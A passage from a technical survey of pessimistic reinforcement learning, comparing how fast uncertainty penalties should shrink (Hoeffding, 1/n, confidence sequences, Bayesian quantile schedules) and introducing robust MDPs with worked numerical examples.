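| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.7% | 40% |

(The standard penalty does better than its promised 5% because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1.)

With the 1/n penalty, the agent accepts the new action at about n = 39, when the proper margin is still 0.20, instead of at n = 150. If the new action really gives a reward of 1 only 45% of the time, it passes after 39 trials in about 3% of cases, compared with fewer than one in a thousand under the standard penalty. From about n = 60, the 1/n penalty is smaller than one standard deviation of the average reward, so it no longer covers even an ordinary error.

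The possible damage is bounded, as it is in Kolter and Ng's bandit. The difference between the two penalties peaks at 0.10 when n = 40 and falls to 0.035 by n = 1,000. With that much data, the average is accurate enough that an agent can drop its penalty altogether without making large mistakes. Most of the risk is at intermediate n, where the penalty is mostly gone but much of the error remains. Doubling c halves the largest difference and moves it to n = 160, but it also doubles the penalty at n = 10, where the standard one was already sufficient.

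This gets worse when the agent chooses among many actions. Suppose it has tried each of a hundred new actions 1,000 times, and each is truly worth 0.49. The highest observed average will be about 0.53. The 1/n penalty removes only 0.004, so the agent almost always leaves the safe action for one that is slightly worse. The standard penalty, widened to cover a hundred actions, is 0.06 and keeps the agent on the safe action. The mistake loses only 0.01 per round here, and whether that justifies the wider margin depends on how many rounds follow.

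### Which mistakes correct themselves

An agent keeps collecting evidence about an action it wrongly accepts but collects none about an action it wrongly avoids. Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that even partial avoidance can bias what people believe.

In Denrell's example, the true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner samples twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and one more if they didn't. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. The mean estimate across learners is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias arises because later samples dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is 1/6, whereas after −1 it is −2/3.

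Bayesian learners, who weigh their evidence by how much of it there is, don't entirely avoid this bias. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average, but that most of them underestimate an option if payoffs and priors are bell-shaped and they sample it more after a good start. The bias fades if sampling continues for long enough, so it can persist in an agent that stops sampling altogether.

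Kolter and Ng's agent makes a lasting mistake because it gives up on a good arm. At first, a pessimistic agent whose penalty falls too fast makes a temporary mistake instead, by accepting a bad action. Suppose the bad action from before, with its true rate of 45%, has 24 successes in 39 trials when the agent accepts it. Two failures in a row would bring its low end back below 50%, and the agent would return to the safe action.

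But the same two failures would also make the agent stop using an action whose true average reward is 0.60, and it would then have no way to find out that it had been unlucky. Making the penalty smaller doesn't solve this, because an agent with no penalty can abandon a good action in the same way. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version in a model of customers who each choose between two products after reading all the earlier reviews. If every customer is pessimistic, to whatever degree, the chance that nearly all of them end up with the worse product is similar to the chance when they all go by plain averages. A small share of optimists greatly reduces the damage, because they keep reviewing the neglected product.

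Self-correction therefore gives only limited support for a fast-falling penalty. It requires an agent that keeps acting and seeing results. An offline agent gets no new data after either kind of mistake, and some harms cannot be undone. In Saketos and colleagues' deferral system, over-acceptance was the mistake that persisted, because it ended the feedback.

### The cost of checking repeatedly

Even a penalty of the right order, 1/√n, is too small if the agent checks it repeatedly, because the 5% chance of error applies to a single n chosen in advance. If the agent recalculates the low end after every trial and acts as soon as it passes 0.50, the low end must be right at every n the agent reaches.

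The same problem arises in statistics when experimenters keep testing until a result looks significant. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares two groups of pupils with no real difference between them, testing 100 times as each group grows from 10 to 1,000 pupils. A test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false alarm at some point in 37.6% of runs, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with no limit on the data, the chance of a false alarm typically reaches 100%. This can take a very long time, but *Always Valid Inference* (2015) finds that in practice error rates are already more than twice the nominal level at 10,000 observations.

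The law of the iterated logarithm explains why. As n grows, the average of independent observations keeps returning to a distance of about

σ √(2 ln ln n / n)

from the true mean, infinitely often. The extra factor, ln ln n, grows extremely slowly. It is 1.9 at a thousand observations, 2.6 at a million and 3.0 at a billion. Still, it grows without limit, so it eventually overtakes any constant. For rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability, this distance equals √(ln ln n / 2n), and it passes the standard penalty of √(ln 20 / 2n) when ln n reaches 20, at about 485 million observations. Individual runs can cross the line much earlier.

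A simple remedy is to lower the permitted chance of error at each check. Let the agent allow an error of δ_t = δ_0/t² after t observations of the action. The sum of 1/t² over all t is about 1.64, so with δ_0 = 0.03 the total chance of ever being wrong is at most 5%, however long the agent goes on checking. The penalty becomes

√(ln(t²/δ_0) / 2t),

which falls a little more slowly than 1/√t, because of the ln t hidden inside.

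This schedule is wasteful because it treats each check as a separate chance of error. The average after 1,001 observations is almost the same as after 1,000, so if one is accurate, the other nearly always is too. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, therefore divide time into periods, each twice as long as the last. They construct one boundary that holds throughout each period and split the 5% among the periods instead of among the observations. A million observations make up only about 20 periods. The number of periods grows as ln t, and the chance of error appears inside a logarithm, so the correction grows as ln ln t. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no valid correction can grow more slowly.

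The result is a confidence sequence: a range after every observation, such that with probability at least 95%, all the ranges contain the true value. For rewards between 0 and 1, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives the penalty

0.85 √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / t).

The table compares the three penalties at 5%.

| Observations | Valid at one fixed n | δ_0/t² schedule | Confidence sequence |
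|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.636 | 0.566 |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.252 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.093 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Accepts 0.60 over 0.50 at | 150 | about 850 | about 380 |

The confidence sequence is 46% wider than the fixed penalty at ten observations and 70% wider at a million, while the simple schedule ends up more than three times as wide. Howard and colleagues recommend the confidence sequence's formula only when a simple expression is essential, because numerical methods give somewhat tighter ranges. With any method, a range that is tighter around 100 observations has to be looser around 100,000, so a designer should tune it for the stage at which the agent is likely to decide.

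An agent that doesn't need to check constantly can accept the new action sooner. With ten reviews at dates fixed in advance, it can allow a 0.5% chance of error at each, and it will accept the new action at the first review after about n = 265. Between reviews it has to ignore what it sees. An offline agent that analyses a fixed dataset once needs no such correction, but it does need one if someone keeps adding data and rerunning the analysis until a new policy passes.

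Unlimited checking also makes real improvements harder to detect. In the simulated school study in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, methods that remain valid under continuous monitoring detected a real effect in 17–21% of runs by the time there were 200 pupils per group, while a single test planned for that size detected it in 52%. A pessimistic agent that used such methods would similarly stay with the safe action for longer.

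### Reinforcement learning with bounds that hold at all times

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, brought these bounds into reinforcement learning. They note that several earlier algorithms relied on confidence bounds that hold for only finitely many episodes and must eventually fail by the law of the iterated logarithm. Their own optimistic algorithm, UBEV, uses a width of

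√((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n)

for an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policies converge to optimal ones.

Other algorithms use a width of about √(ln T / n), where T is the total number of episodes so far. The bonus for a neglected action then rises over time, even without new data on it, so the agent eventually tries it again. Dann and colleagues found that this slowed learning in their experiments, but they also proved that an algorithm must try each arm infinitely often to keep its expected regret growing more slowly than time on every bandit problem.

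For a pessimist, the same formula has the opposite effect. The penalty √(ln T / 2n) for an action with ten observations would rise from 0.59 at T = 1,000 to 0.83 at T = 1,000,000, so the agent would become more averse to the action just because time had passed. A correction based on the action's own count avoids this.

The agent still has a reason to consider T in advance. Banihashem and colleagues show that if every agent's confidence range has a width proportional to √(η/n), with η constant, the chance of a lasting failure is at least about e^(−η), up to a constant in the exponent. Total regret then grows in proportion to T. To prevent that, η has to grow with ln T. The ln ln n correction keeps the probability of ever being wrong at, say, 5%, but it doesn't reduce the loss when the agent is wrong. If a wrong acceptance is permanent and loses 0.05 per round, a 5% chance of it loses 2,500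 units on average over a million rounds. Reducing this to 10 units means lowering the chance of error to 0.02%, which makes the standard penalty about 70% larger. So an agent whose mistakes would last longer needs to be more reliable, which requires a larger penalty.

More recent work applies confidence sequences to pessimistic calculations. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs a set of plausible transition probabilities that, with the stated probability, contains the true ones at all times. It then computes the lowest value an action could have under any probabilities in the set, which requires a search over only one variable. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) similarly computes lower limits on the values of whole policies. These limits hold at all times, so someone comparing policies can stop whenever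 they like without invalidating them.

### When 1/n is legitimate

Kolter and Ng proposed an algorithm with a 1/n bonus in the same paper that proves such bonuses fail the PAC-MDP standard. The algorithm adds β/(1 + n) to the reward of each action, where n includes any observations implied by the agent's prior beliefs. They prove that, in all but a polynomial number of steps, it does nearly as well as the ideal Bayesian agent, which fully accounts for what it might learn when it plans. The two results are consistent because the ideal Bayesian agent also fails the PAC-MDP standard. It maximizes expected reward over a limited number of steps, so it doesn't explore an action if doing so is unlikely to increase its reward within those steps.

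Kolter and Ng's bonus shrinks as 1/n because that is roughly how much one more observation can change the agent's estimates. If an agent has seen an action ten times, the next result can change its estimated probability of any outcome by at most about 1/11. After a thousand observations, the limit is about 1/1,001. A 1/n bonus is therefore the right size for the value of learning more. But the agent's remaining uncertainty about the true probability is much larger and falls only as 1/√n. A pessimistic agent's penalty has to cover that uncertainty, so Kolter and Ng's result doesn't justify a 1/n penalty.

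In a small simulated chain of five states, the 1/n bonus earned more reward than MBIE-EB's 1/√n bonus when each used its best β. Kolter and Ng stress that this isn't a rigorous evaluation. They also found that a strong but wrong prior hurt performance, because the prior's imaginary observations shrank the bonus while giving a poor model of the environment. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a later paper on deep reinforcement learning, draws on the theorem to argue that bonuses proportional to information gain shrink too quickly for near-optimal exploration. It recommends a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is a pseudo-count.

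A 1/n bonus also works well when the agent's only task is to gather data. In reward-free exploration, an agent explores an MDP without seeing any rewards and must then plan well for whatever reward function it is given. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) uses a 1/n bonus and reduces the exploration needed by a factor of H, the number of steps in an episode, compared with an earlier algorithm. Because the bonus falls quickly once the agent has tried an action, the agent moves on to others sooner.

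The algorithm's bonus bounds the squared error, so it falls as 1/n when the error falls as 1/√n. To decide when it has explored enough, the algorithm adds up the bonuses along a path and takes the square root of the total, so the error it guarantees still falls at the usual 1/√n rate. A designer who used this bonus directly as a penalty would leave out the square root.

For actions with almost no randomness, the error can fall as 1/n. Suppose an action has succeeded in all n trials. If its true failure rate were f, the probability of this would be (1 − f)^n, which is below 5% when f exceeds about 3/n. The agent can therefore use a penalty of 3/n. After a hundred trials this is 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the Hoeffding penalty. Once the action fails, the penalty must include a term that falls as 1/√n.

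The Bernstein penalty makes this change automatically, since its 1/√n term is proportional to the observed spread. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, prove that with such a penalty, the loss in a deterministic system falls as 1/n. Their bound for a simpler penalty of H/√n doesn't improve in that case. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, show the same advantage outside reinforcement learning. In some problems, penalizing the observed variance gives a loss of order 1/n, while using only the average gives 1/√n.

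The remaining case is an offline problem with a clear gap between the best action and the next best. In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) note that theory predicted the loss of a common offline method would fall as 1/√n, but in practice it often falls much faster. In their simulation, with datasets of 64 to 512 observations, it fell roughly as 1/n^0.96.

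Their explanation is that an error in an estimate does harm only if it changes the choice. With many different states, the gap in value between the best two actions is large in some and small in others. The agent is likely to choose wrongly only where the gap is smaller than its estimation error, which is of order 1/√n. If small gaps are no more common than others, the share of such states is also of order 1/√n, and so is the loss in each of them. Multiplying the two gives an overall loss of order 1/n. With finitely many states, there is a smallest gap, and the loss falls exponentially once the errors are well below it.

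The new action in the worked example shows the exponential case. If its true mean reward is 0.60, the chance that its observed average is below 0.50 after n trials is at most e^(−0.02n). That is 5% at n = 150 and less than 0.005% at n = 500. A designer who knew that every new action was at least 0.10 better or worse than the safe one could drop the penalty after 150 trials and compare averages. But the agent doesn't usually know the gap, and an estimate of the gap has the same errors as the averages it comes from.

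Hu and colleagues' agent has no penalty, and their result assumes data that cover the relevant states and actions well. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) shows that a pessimistic agent can benefit from the gap with much weaker coverage. Its algorithm uses the ordinary Bernstein penalty and doesn't need the gap as an input. To reach a loss of ε, it needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/(ε × gap) instead of 1/ε². With ε = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, that is a tenth as many episodes, before accounting for a somewhat worse dependence on the length of the task.

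They also prove that a gap alone can't improve the rate beyond 1/ε. If the best policy and the logging policy both visit some state only 1% of the time, the dataset may contain almost no information about what to do there, however large the gap is. But if every state on the best policy's path appears in the data with at least some minimum frequency, a finite dataset is enough to find an exactly optimal policy with high probability. In both results the loss falls faster than the penalty, so the agent benefits from the gap while keeping its full penalty.

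## Bayesian schedules: acting on a low quantile of the posterior

Penalties based on Hoeffding's inequality are often wider than necessary. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models of the world, and updates it with each observation to get the posterior. It can use the posterior to set its penalty, for example by valuing each action at the 5th percentile of its possible values under the posterior.

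### Updating with imaginary counts

Suppose an action can lead to a goal, to a pit or back to the starting state, with unknown probabilities. The usual prior over these probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number for each possible next state. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) explains, the agent updates this distribution just by adding one to a state's number each time it observes a transition to that state.

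| Next state | Prior | Observed in 10 trials | Posterior | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Pit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |

The numbers in the prior act as imaginary observations. Here there are three, one for each next state, so the prior is uniform and every combination of probabilities starts out equally plausible. After the ten trials, the probability of reaching the goal has a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. With a hundred trials in the same proportions, it would be 0.05.

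A pessimistic agent acts on a low quantile of the posterior. The α-quantile of an uncertain quantity is the smallest number that the quantity is at or below with probability at least α. A lower α makes the agent more pessimistic, and an α above 0.5 makes it optimistic.

In the earlier worked example, a safe action pays 0.50 and a new one has averaged 0.60. If the new action's rewards are 0 or 1 and the prior is uniform, the 5% quantile rises above 0.50 at about n = 70. The Hoeffding penalty delayed acceptance until n = 150 because it uses only an upper bound on the chance of error, which can be calculated directly from the posterior.

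That figure depends on the prior. The table shows when the same agent accepts the new action under different priors, assuming the observed average stays at 0.60.

| Imaginary successes | Imaginary failures | Trials before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 70 |
| 10 | 10 | about 85 |
| 2 | 18 | about 200 |
| 20 | 180 | about 1,100 |
| 18 | 2 | none |

A strong prior slows learning in either direction. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider this an advantage when data are scarce, because the prior keeps a few observations from badly misleading the agent. But the agent in the last row accepts the new action without trying it. If the action succeeds only 45% of the time, and the observed success rate matches, the agent needs about 37 trials to reject it. With a prior of 180 imaginary successes and 20 imaginary failures, it needs about 1,000.

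Liu and Li, as reported by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, studied how the prior affects Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With two arms and two candidate models, regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p) when the prior gives the true model a small probability p, and at most of order √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, raising p from 1% to 99% makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

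A uniform prior can also be strong. With 100 possible next states, it amounts to 100 imaginary observations of every action. Suppose half of these states are good and half are bad. Before any data, the agent's 5% quantile for the chance of reaching a good state is already 0.42. If the true chance is 0.20 and the data match it, the quantile is still 0.29 after 100 visits and takes nearly 1,900 visits to fall to 0.20. Until then, the agent overestimates the action, even though it uses a low quantile to be pessimistic.

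### The penalty at a fixed level

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows how quickly this kind of penalty shrinks in an MDP where the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. For each state and action, the agent computes the posterior α-quantile of the next state's average value. It adds the immediate reward and passes the result back to earlier states, as in value iteration.

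They prove that, for a fixed policy and a large amount of data, the quantile differs from the true average by a random error plus a systematic shift of

z_α √(Var[V(s′)] / n).

The first factor, z_α, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the probability below it. It is −1.64 for α = 0.05, −0.84 for 0.20, zero for 0.50 and +1.28 for 0.90. The shift is a penalty when z_α is negative and a bonus when it is positive.

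V(s′) is the value of the next state, and its variance measures how much that value depends on where the action leads. If all the possible next states are equally good, the shift is zero, even if the agent knows little about which one will follow. The last factor, n, is the number of times the agent has visited the state under this policy. If the policy spends a steady share of its time in each state, n grows in proportion to N, the total number of observations, so the shift falls as 1/√N.

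For example, if the next state's value has a standard deviation of 2, an agent that keeps α at 0.05 subtracts 0.33 after 100 visits and 0.033 after 10,000, so the penalty shrinks without any schedule.

The shifts add up over the steps of a plan, as in pessimistic value iteration. Song and colleagues' agent discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. If every state has the same shift, the total is γ/(1 − γ) times that shift. With γ = 0.9, this is nine times, so the penalty of 0.33 becomes about 3.

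Because these penalties add up, the level at each step isn't the level for the whole plan. Suppose 16 states contribute equally to a plan's value, and the agent uses the 20% quantile at each. The 16 penalties add up in full, while the independent random errors partly cancel. The plan's estimated value is then about 3.4 standard deviations below the truth on average, which corresponds to a level of about 0.04%.

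The guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for finite data is much weaker because it does not use this cancellation. It requires the agent to use the 0.66% quantile at each step to ensure, with 90% posterior probability, that a policy's true value is at least the agent's estimate in all 16 states.

### Why the level might have to move

Like a count-based penalty, a fixed low quantile can stop the agent from learning. Song and colleagues give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of c per step and a venture that might give a reward of 1 per step forever. Testing the venture gives up one step's reward and reveals whether the venture delivers.

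Suppose c = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the agent thinks the venture is real with 80% probability. At α = 0.1 it values the venture at zero. The test looks worthless too, because the calculation uses today's posterior for every later step and leaves out what the test would reveal. The agent takes the safe action, learns nothing from it, and faces the same choice again. If the venture is real, the agent gets a discounted total of 5 when it could have had 8.1. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap.

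Their remedy is a schedule that raises α itself:

α_k(s,a) = max(1 − δ · r_k(s,a) · g_k, floor), with g_k = ln(2k) / √k.

Here k indexes the periods between updates. After every step, the agent starts a new period with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 a period lasts ten steps on average. At the start of each period, the agent updates its posterior, recomputes the levels and solves for a new policy. The designer chooses δ, which controls how long caution lasts, and the floor, which is the most pessimistic level allowed. The relative visit count r_k is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state, counted as at least one, divided by the average count over all states and actions.

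The table gives the level for δ = 1, r = 1 and a floor of 0.01.

| Period k | g_k | Level α_k | z_α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.01 (floor) | −2.33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.62 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.76 | +0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.29 |

The agent becomes more cautious over the first few periods because ln(2k) at first grows faster than √k. It then becomes less cautious, and from about k = 121 it is optimistic. The quantile level keeps rising towards 1, but the resulting bonus still shrinks if the number of visits n keeps growing, because z_α grows much more slowly than the √n it is divided by.

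The relative count makes the agent most optimistic about the actions it has tried least. At k = 100, an action with a fifth of the average number of visits has a level of 0.89, while one with twice the average is at the floor. A count-based penalty would instead make the agent more pessimistic about the less-visited action.

An action's level can therefore rise without any new evidence about it. Suppose there are 12 combinations of state and action, δ is 5 and γ is 0.9, and the agent spends its first 190 steps on a single combination. The level of every untried combination will then have risen to about 0.75. The justification must be that exploring is worthwhile, but the formula doesn't include the time remaining, so an agent would be most optimistic near the end of its run, when new knowledge is least useful.

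### The regret bounds

Song and colleagues measure regret in two ways. The first compares the agent's policy with the best policy in the true environment. The second compares it with the most cautious policy the schedule allows, which solves the problem at the floor level under the agent's current posterior. For this comparison, they value both policies at that level. In both cases, they sum the shortfall in discounted future reward over all steps and average over environments drawn from the prior.

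Against the true best policy, the regret over T steps with S states and A actions is at most of order

√(SAT) / (1 − γ)² + δSA√T / (1 − γ)² + SA / (1 − γ)³,

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the floor. The bound against the cautious policy is similar but has no δ term. Since both grow as √T, the average regret per step falls to zero.

The δ term is the loss added by early caution, and it explains the form of g_k. The proof requires the agent to overestimate the best policy's value in most periods. In period k, the chance that it fails to is at most δSA·g_k, and the proof counts each failure as the worst possible loss. Summing g_k over K periods gives a total of order √K, up to a logarithm. If g_k fell only as k^(−1/4), the total would be of order K^(3/4), and the proof would no longer give the √T rate.

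The theorem therefore limits how long caution can last but barely limits how early it can end. A smaller δ shrinks the middle term and affects the rest only through logarithms. To match the best known rates, Song and colleagues suggest δ = 1/√(SA) when early caution isn't a priority. With 12 state-action pairs, δ is 0.29 and the level for an action with an average number of visits never falls below 0.70, so the agent is optimistic about such actions from the start.

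### The experiments

Song and colleagues compared their schedule with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with a version of Thompson sampling that draws a new model at the start of each period. They set the floor at 0.2, ran each agent for 4,500 steps and averaged over 100 runs.

RiverSwim tests whether an agent explores. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of six or ten states, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 per step, and the large reward is at the far right. In the chain of six, the agent with a fixed level of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned close to 0.005 per step, while the agent at 0.5 reached the right end more often. In the chain of ten, the agent stayed near the start at all three fixed levels, and its regret grew roughly in proportion to time. This included the agent at 0.5, which has almost no pessimism, so removing pessimism wasn't enough to make the agent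 explore. The adaptive schedule had lower regret than Thompson sampling on both chains and reached the right end sooner.

In the other test, a version of FrozenLake, exploring can leave the agent stuck. The agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to a goal. A shortcut can take it close to the goal, but drops it into a hole 70% of the time in one variant and 90% in another. Each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.2. Here the adaptive schedule and all the fixed levels had lower regret than Thompson sampling, which sometimes drew a model that made the shortcut look safe. A fixed level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, and 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3.

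In FrozenLake, the adaptive agent's policies also generally had the highest 10% quantile of total value under the posterior, so the agent was cautious by its own beliefs as well as successful in the true environment. But falling into a hole only delays the agent by five steps on average, and it can then try again. Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration, where some actions are harmful no matter how much data the agent has.

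The settings in these experiments, δ = 5 for the shorter chain and δ = 10 for the longer chain and FrozenLake, are far from those that produce the gradual fading in the table above. With δ = 5, an action with average visits leaves the floor only after about 2,900 periods, and the run had about 450. With δ = 10, it leaves after about 17,000 periods. By the end of the runs, the level had passed 0.5 only for actions with less than about 15–30% of the average number of visits. So the experiments mostly tested an agent that stays cautious about familiar actions, where the penalty is small anyway, and becomes optimistic about neglected ones.

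Song and colleagues also varied δ on FrozenLake without the shortcut. The final regret was 297 with δ = 5, 291 with δ = 10 and 288 with δ = 15, so the choice made little difference. But the test didn't include values near 1 or below, where the bounds are tightest. With the settings for the shorter chain, the δ term of the bound is about 400,000 before logarithmic factors and constants, while the most any agent could lose in 4,500 steps is 45,000. The bound therefore shows how regret grows over very long runs, but it doesn't usefully limit regret in a run this short.

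Another experiment used a continuous version of FrozenLake, in which the agent estimates values with a neural network. The adaptive agent again had lower regret than Thompson sampling. A run took 21 minutes instead of 5.5, mainly because the agent has to estimate the quantiles from many sampled models.

### Percentiles of the whole return

Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed acting on a quantile earlier, in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They looked for the policy with the highest return that the agent can expect to reach with posterior probability 1 − ε. This percentile criterion takes the quantile once, over the value of the whole plan, so it avoids the compounding that comes from taking one at every step. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) explains that such a guarantee is useful in practice because, if the guaranteed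 return is too low, people can collect more data or choose another strategy before they deploy the policy.

Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and one probably doesn't exist. Delage and Mannor found an approximation for Dirichlet priors. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues present it, the agent maximizes its expected return, with a correction for the uncertainty in the transition probabilities. The resulting policy is within order 1/√(εN*) of the best, where N* is the fewest times any action has been tried in any state.

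The approximate method never uses ε to choose the policy. With enough data on every action, the penalty is so small that ignoring it makes little difference at any level. A stricter level needs more data for the same accuracy, five times as much at 1% as at 5%. The condition on N* is also much stronger than single-policy coverage.

In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, Delage and Mannor also connected the criterion to exploration and described it as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the model.

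The level cannot be zero. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that quantile optimization at its extreme setting becomes worst-case optimization. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that with a Dirichlet posterior, the worst case never improves, because the posterior gives every set of transition probabilities some weight however much data the agent has. A penalty at level zero would therefore never shrink. Robust methods avoid this by guarding against a limited set of models and shrinking that set as data arrive.

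Song and colleagues' method of taking a risk measure at each step comes from work on Bayesian risk MDPs. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that the penalty falls as 1/√N at a fixed level. They used the average of all cases below the quantile instead of the quantile itself. For the worst 5%, the average is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean and the quantile is 1.64 below, so the penalty is about a quarter larger at any n. Wang and Zhou's proof assumed independent samples for each state and action, while Song and colleagues' version allows data from a single run of the policy, where each state depends on the one before.

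### Planning to learn

A Bayesian agent can also act without setting a level of pessimism. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state includes both the environment's state and the agent's Dirichlet counts. Taking an action changes both, so when the agent plans ahead, it accounts for what it will have learned by then. It maximizes expected reward, with no penalty or bonus for uncertainty. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, such an agent explores when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds what it expects to lose by exploring.

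This avoids the self-confirming trap. In the example above, the Bayes-adaptive agent values the test at 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5) = 7.4, since it knows it will pursue the venture only if the venture is real. The safe action is worth 5, so the agent runs the test. It would do so if the chance that the venture is real were above about 14%.

But a Bayes-adaptive agent isn't especially averse to permanent loss. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a risky action leads permanently to one of two states, and the agent can only find out which by trying it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance of earning 1 per step and a 10% chance of losing 1 per step, while a safe action pays 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the risky action is worth 7.2 on average and the safe one 5. The Bayes-adaptive agent takes the risk, and in the bad case ends up 14 units worse off than if it had chosen the safe action.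 An agent at α = 0.1 chooses the safe action, which in the good case earns 4 units less than the risky one.

If the rewards measure the harm correctly and the 10% is accurate, the Bayes-adaptive agent is right by its own standard. The case for pessimism is that the rewards or the 10% might be wrong, or that the people affected would not accept the gamble.

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is also impractical except in tiny problems. If every action can lead to any of S states, there are S^t combinations of situation and counts after t steps, or nearly ten million with five states and ten steps. Designers therefore use approximations, such as Kolter and Ng's 1/n bonus. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive approach to offline data, training a policy that adapts to what it observes after deployment. It contrasts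 this with methods that keep one policy-learning scheme and adjust the degree of conservatism after deployment.

### Why a 5% quantile can be wrong more than 5% of the time

If the true environment were drawn at random from the prior, the true value would fall below the posterior's 5% quantile in 5% of cases. An agent acting in one particular environment may have a very different error rate.

The agent with 18 imaginary successes and 2 failures is an extreme case. If the action succeeds 45% of the time, then after ten trials the agent's 5% quantile is above 0.45 whatever the results were, so it always overestimates the action. With enough data the prior's influence fades, and for a fixed policy, Song and colleagues' theorem implies that the one-step quantile is too high in about a fraction α of cases. The agent needs caution most before it has that much data.

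If the prior is right, the agent can check the posterior after every observation, or use it to choose among a hundred actions, without widening its margin as it would have to with the bounds in the previous section. The posterior already reflects everything the agent has seen, so on average the true value falls below the 5% quantile 5% of the time, however often the agent looks.

That advantage disappears when the prior is wrong. In the earlier example, a hundred new actions are each tried 1,000 times and are each truly worth 0.49, while the safe action is worth 0.50. Under an independent uniform prior for each action, it is extremely unlikely that all hundred would be so close together. The agent therefore takes a high average as evidence of a good action and makes no allowance for luck. If rewards are 0 or 1, then in about two thirds of cases at least one action's 5% quantile will be above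 0.50 and the agent will leave the safe action for a worse one.

Song and colleagues' regret bounds have the same limitation, because they average over environments drawn from the prior. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee for a fixed but unknown environment is stronger than an average one when both cover the same models and use the same benchmark. Average regret can be low even if regret is high in environments that are improbable under the prior. If the prior excludes the true environment, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong model, and the penalty will still shrink.

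PAC-Bayesian analysis is meant to keep the benefits of a good prior without relying on the prior being right. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) describe bounds that hold even if the prior is wrong, and that measure how well the prior agrees with the data. An agent can use these bounds to choose between the Bayesian estimate and one based on the data alone. At the time, this work was mostly theoretical, with few experiments.

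## Shrinking uncertainty sets in robust decision problems

A robust agent doesn't need a posterior. It keeps an uncertainty set, which contains the transition models that are plausible given its data, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. The set's radius controls how pessimistic the agent is, as a penalty would, because a larger set contains worse models.

### The worst case over a set of models

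A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) has ordinary states, actions and rewards, but an uncertainty set in place of one fixed list of transition probabilities. The agent solves

max over policies of [min over models in the set of the policy's return].

Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) dates the idea to 1973. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published its standard theory in 2005.

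If the uncertainty set contains the true model, a policy's true return can't be lower than its worst-case return over the set. So if the agent builds the set by a method that captures the true model 95% of the time, the worst-case return is a valid lower bound on the true return at least 95% of the time.

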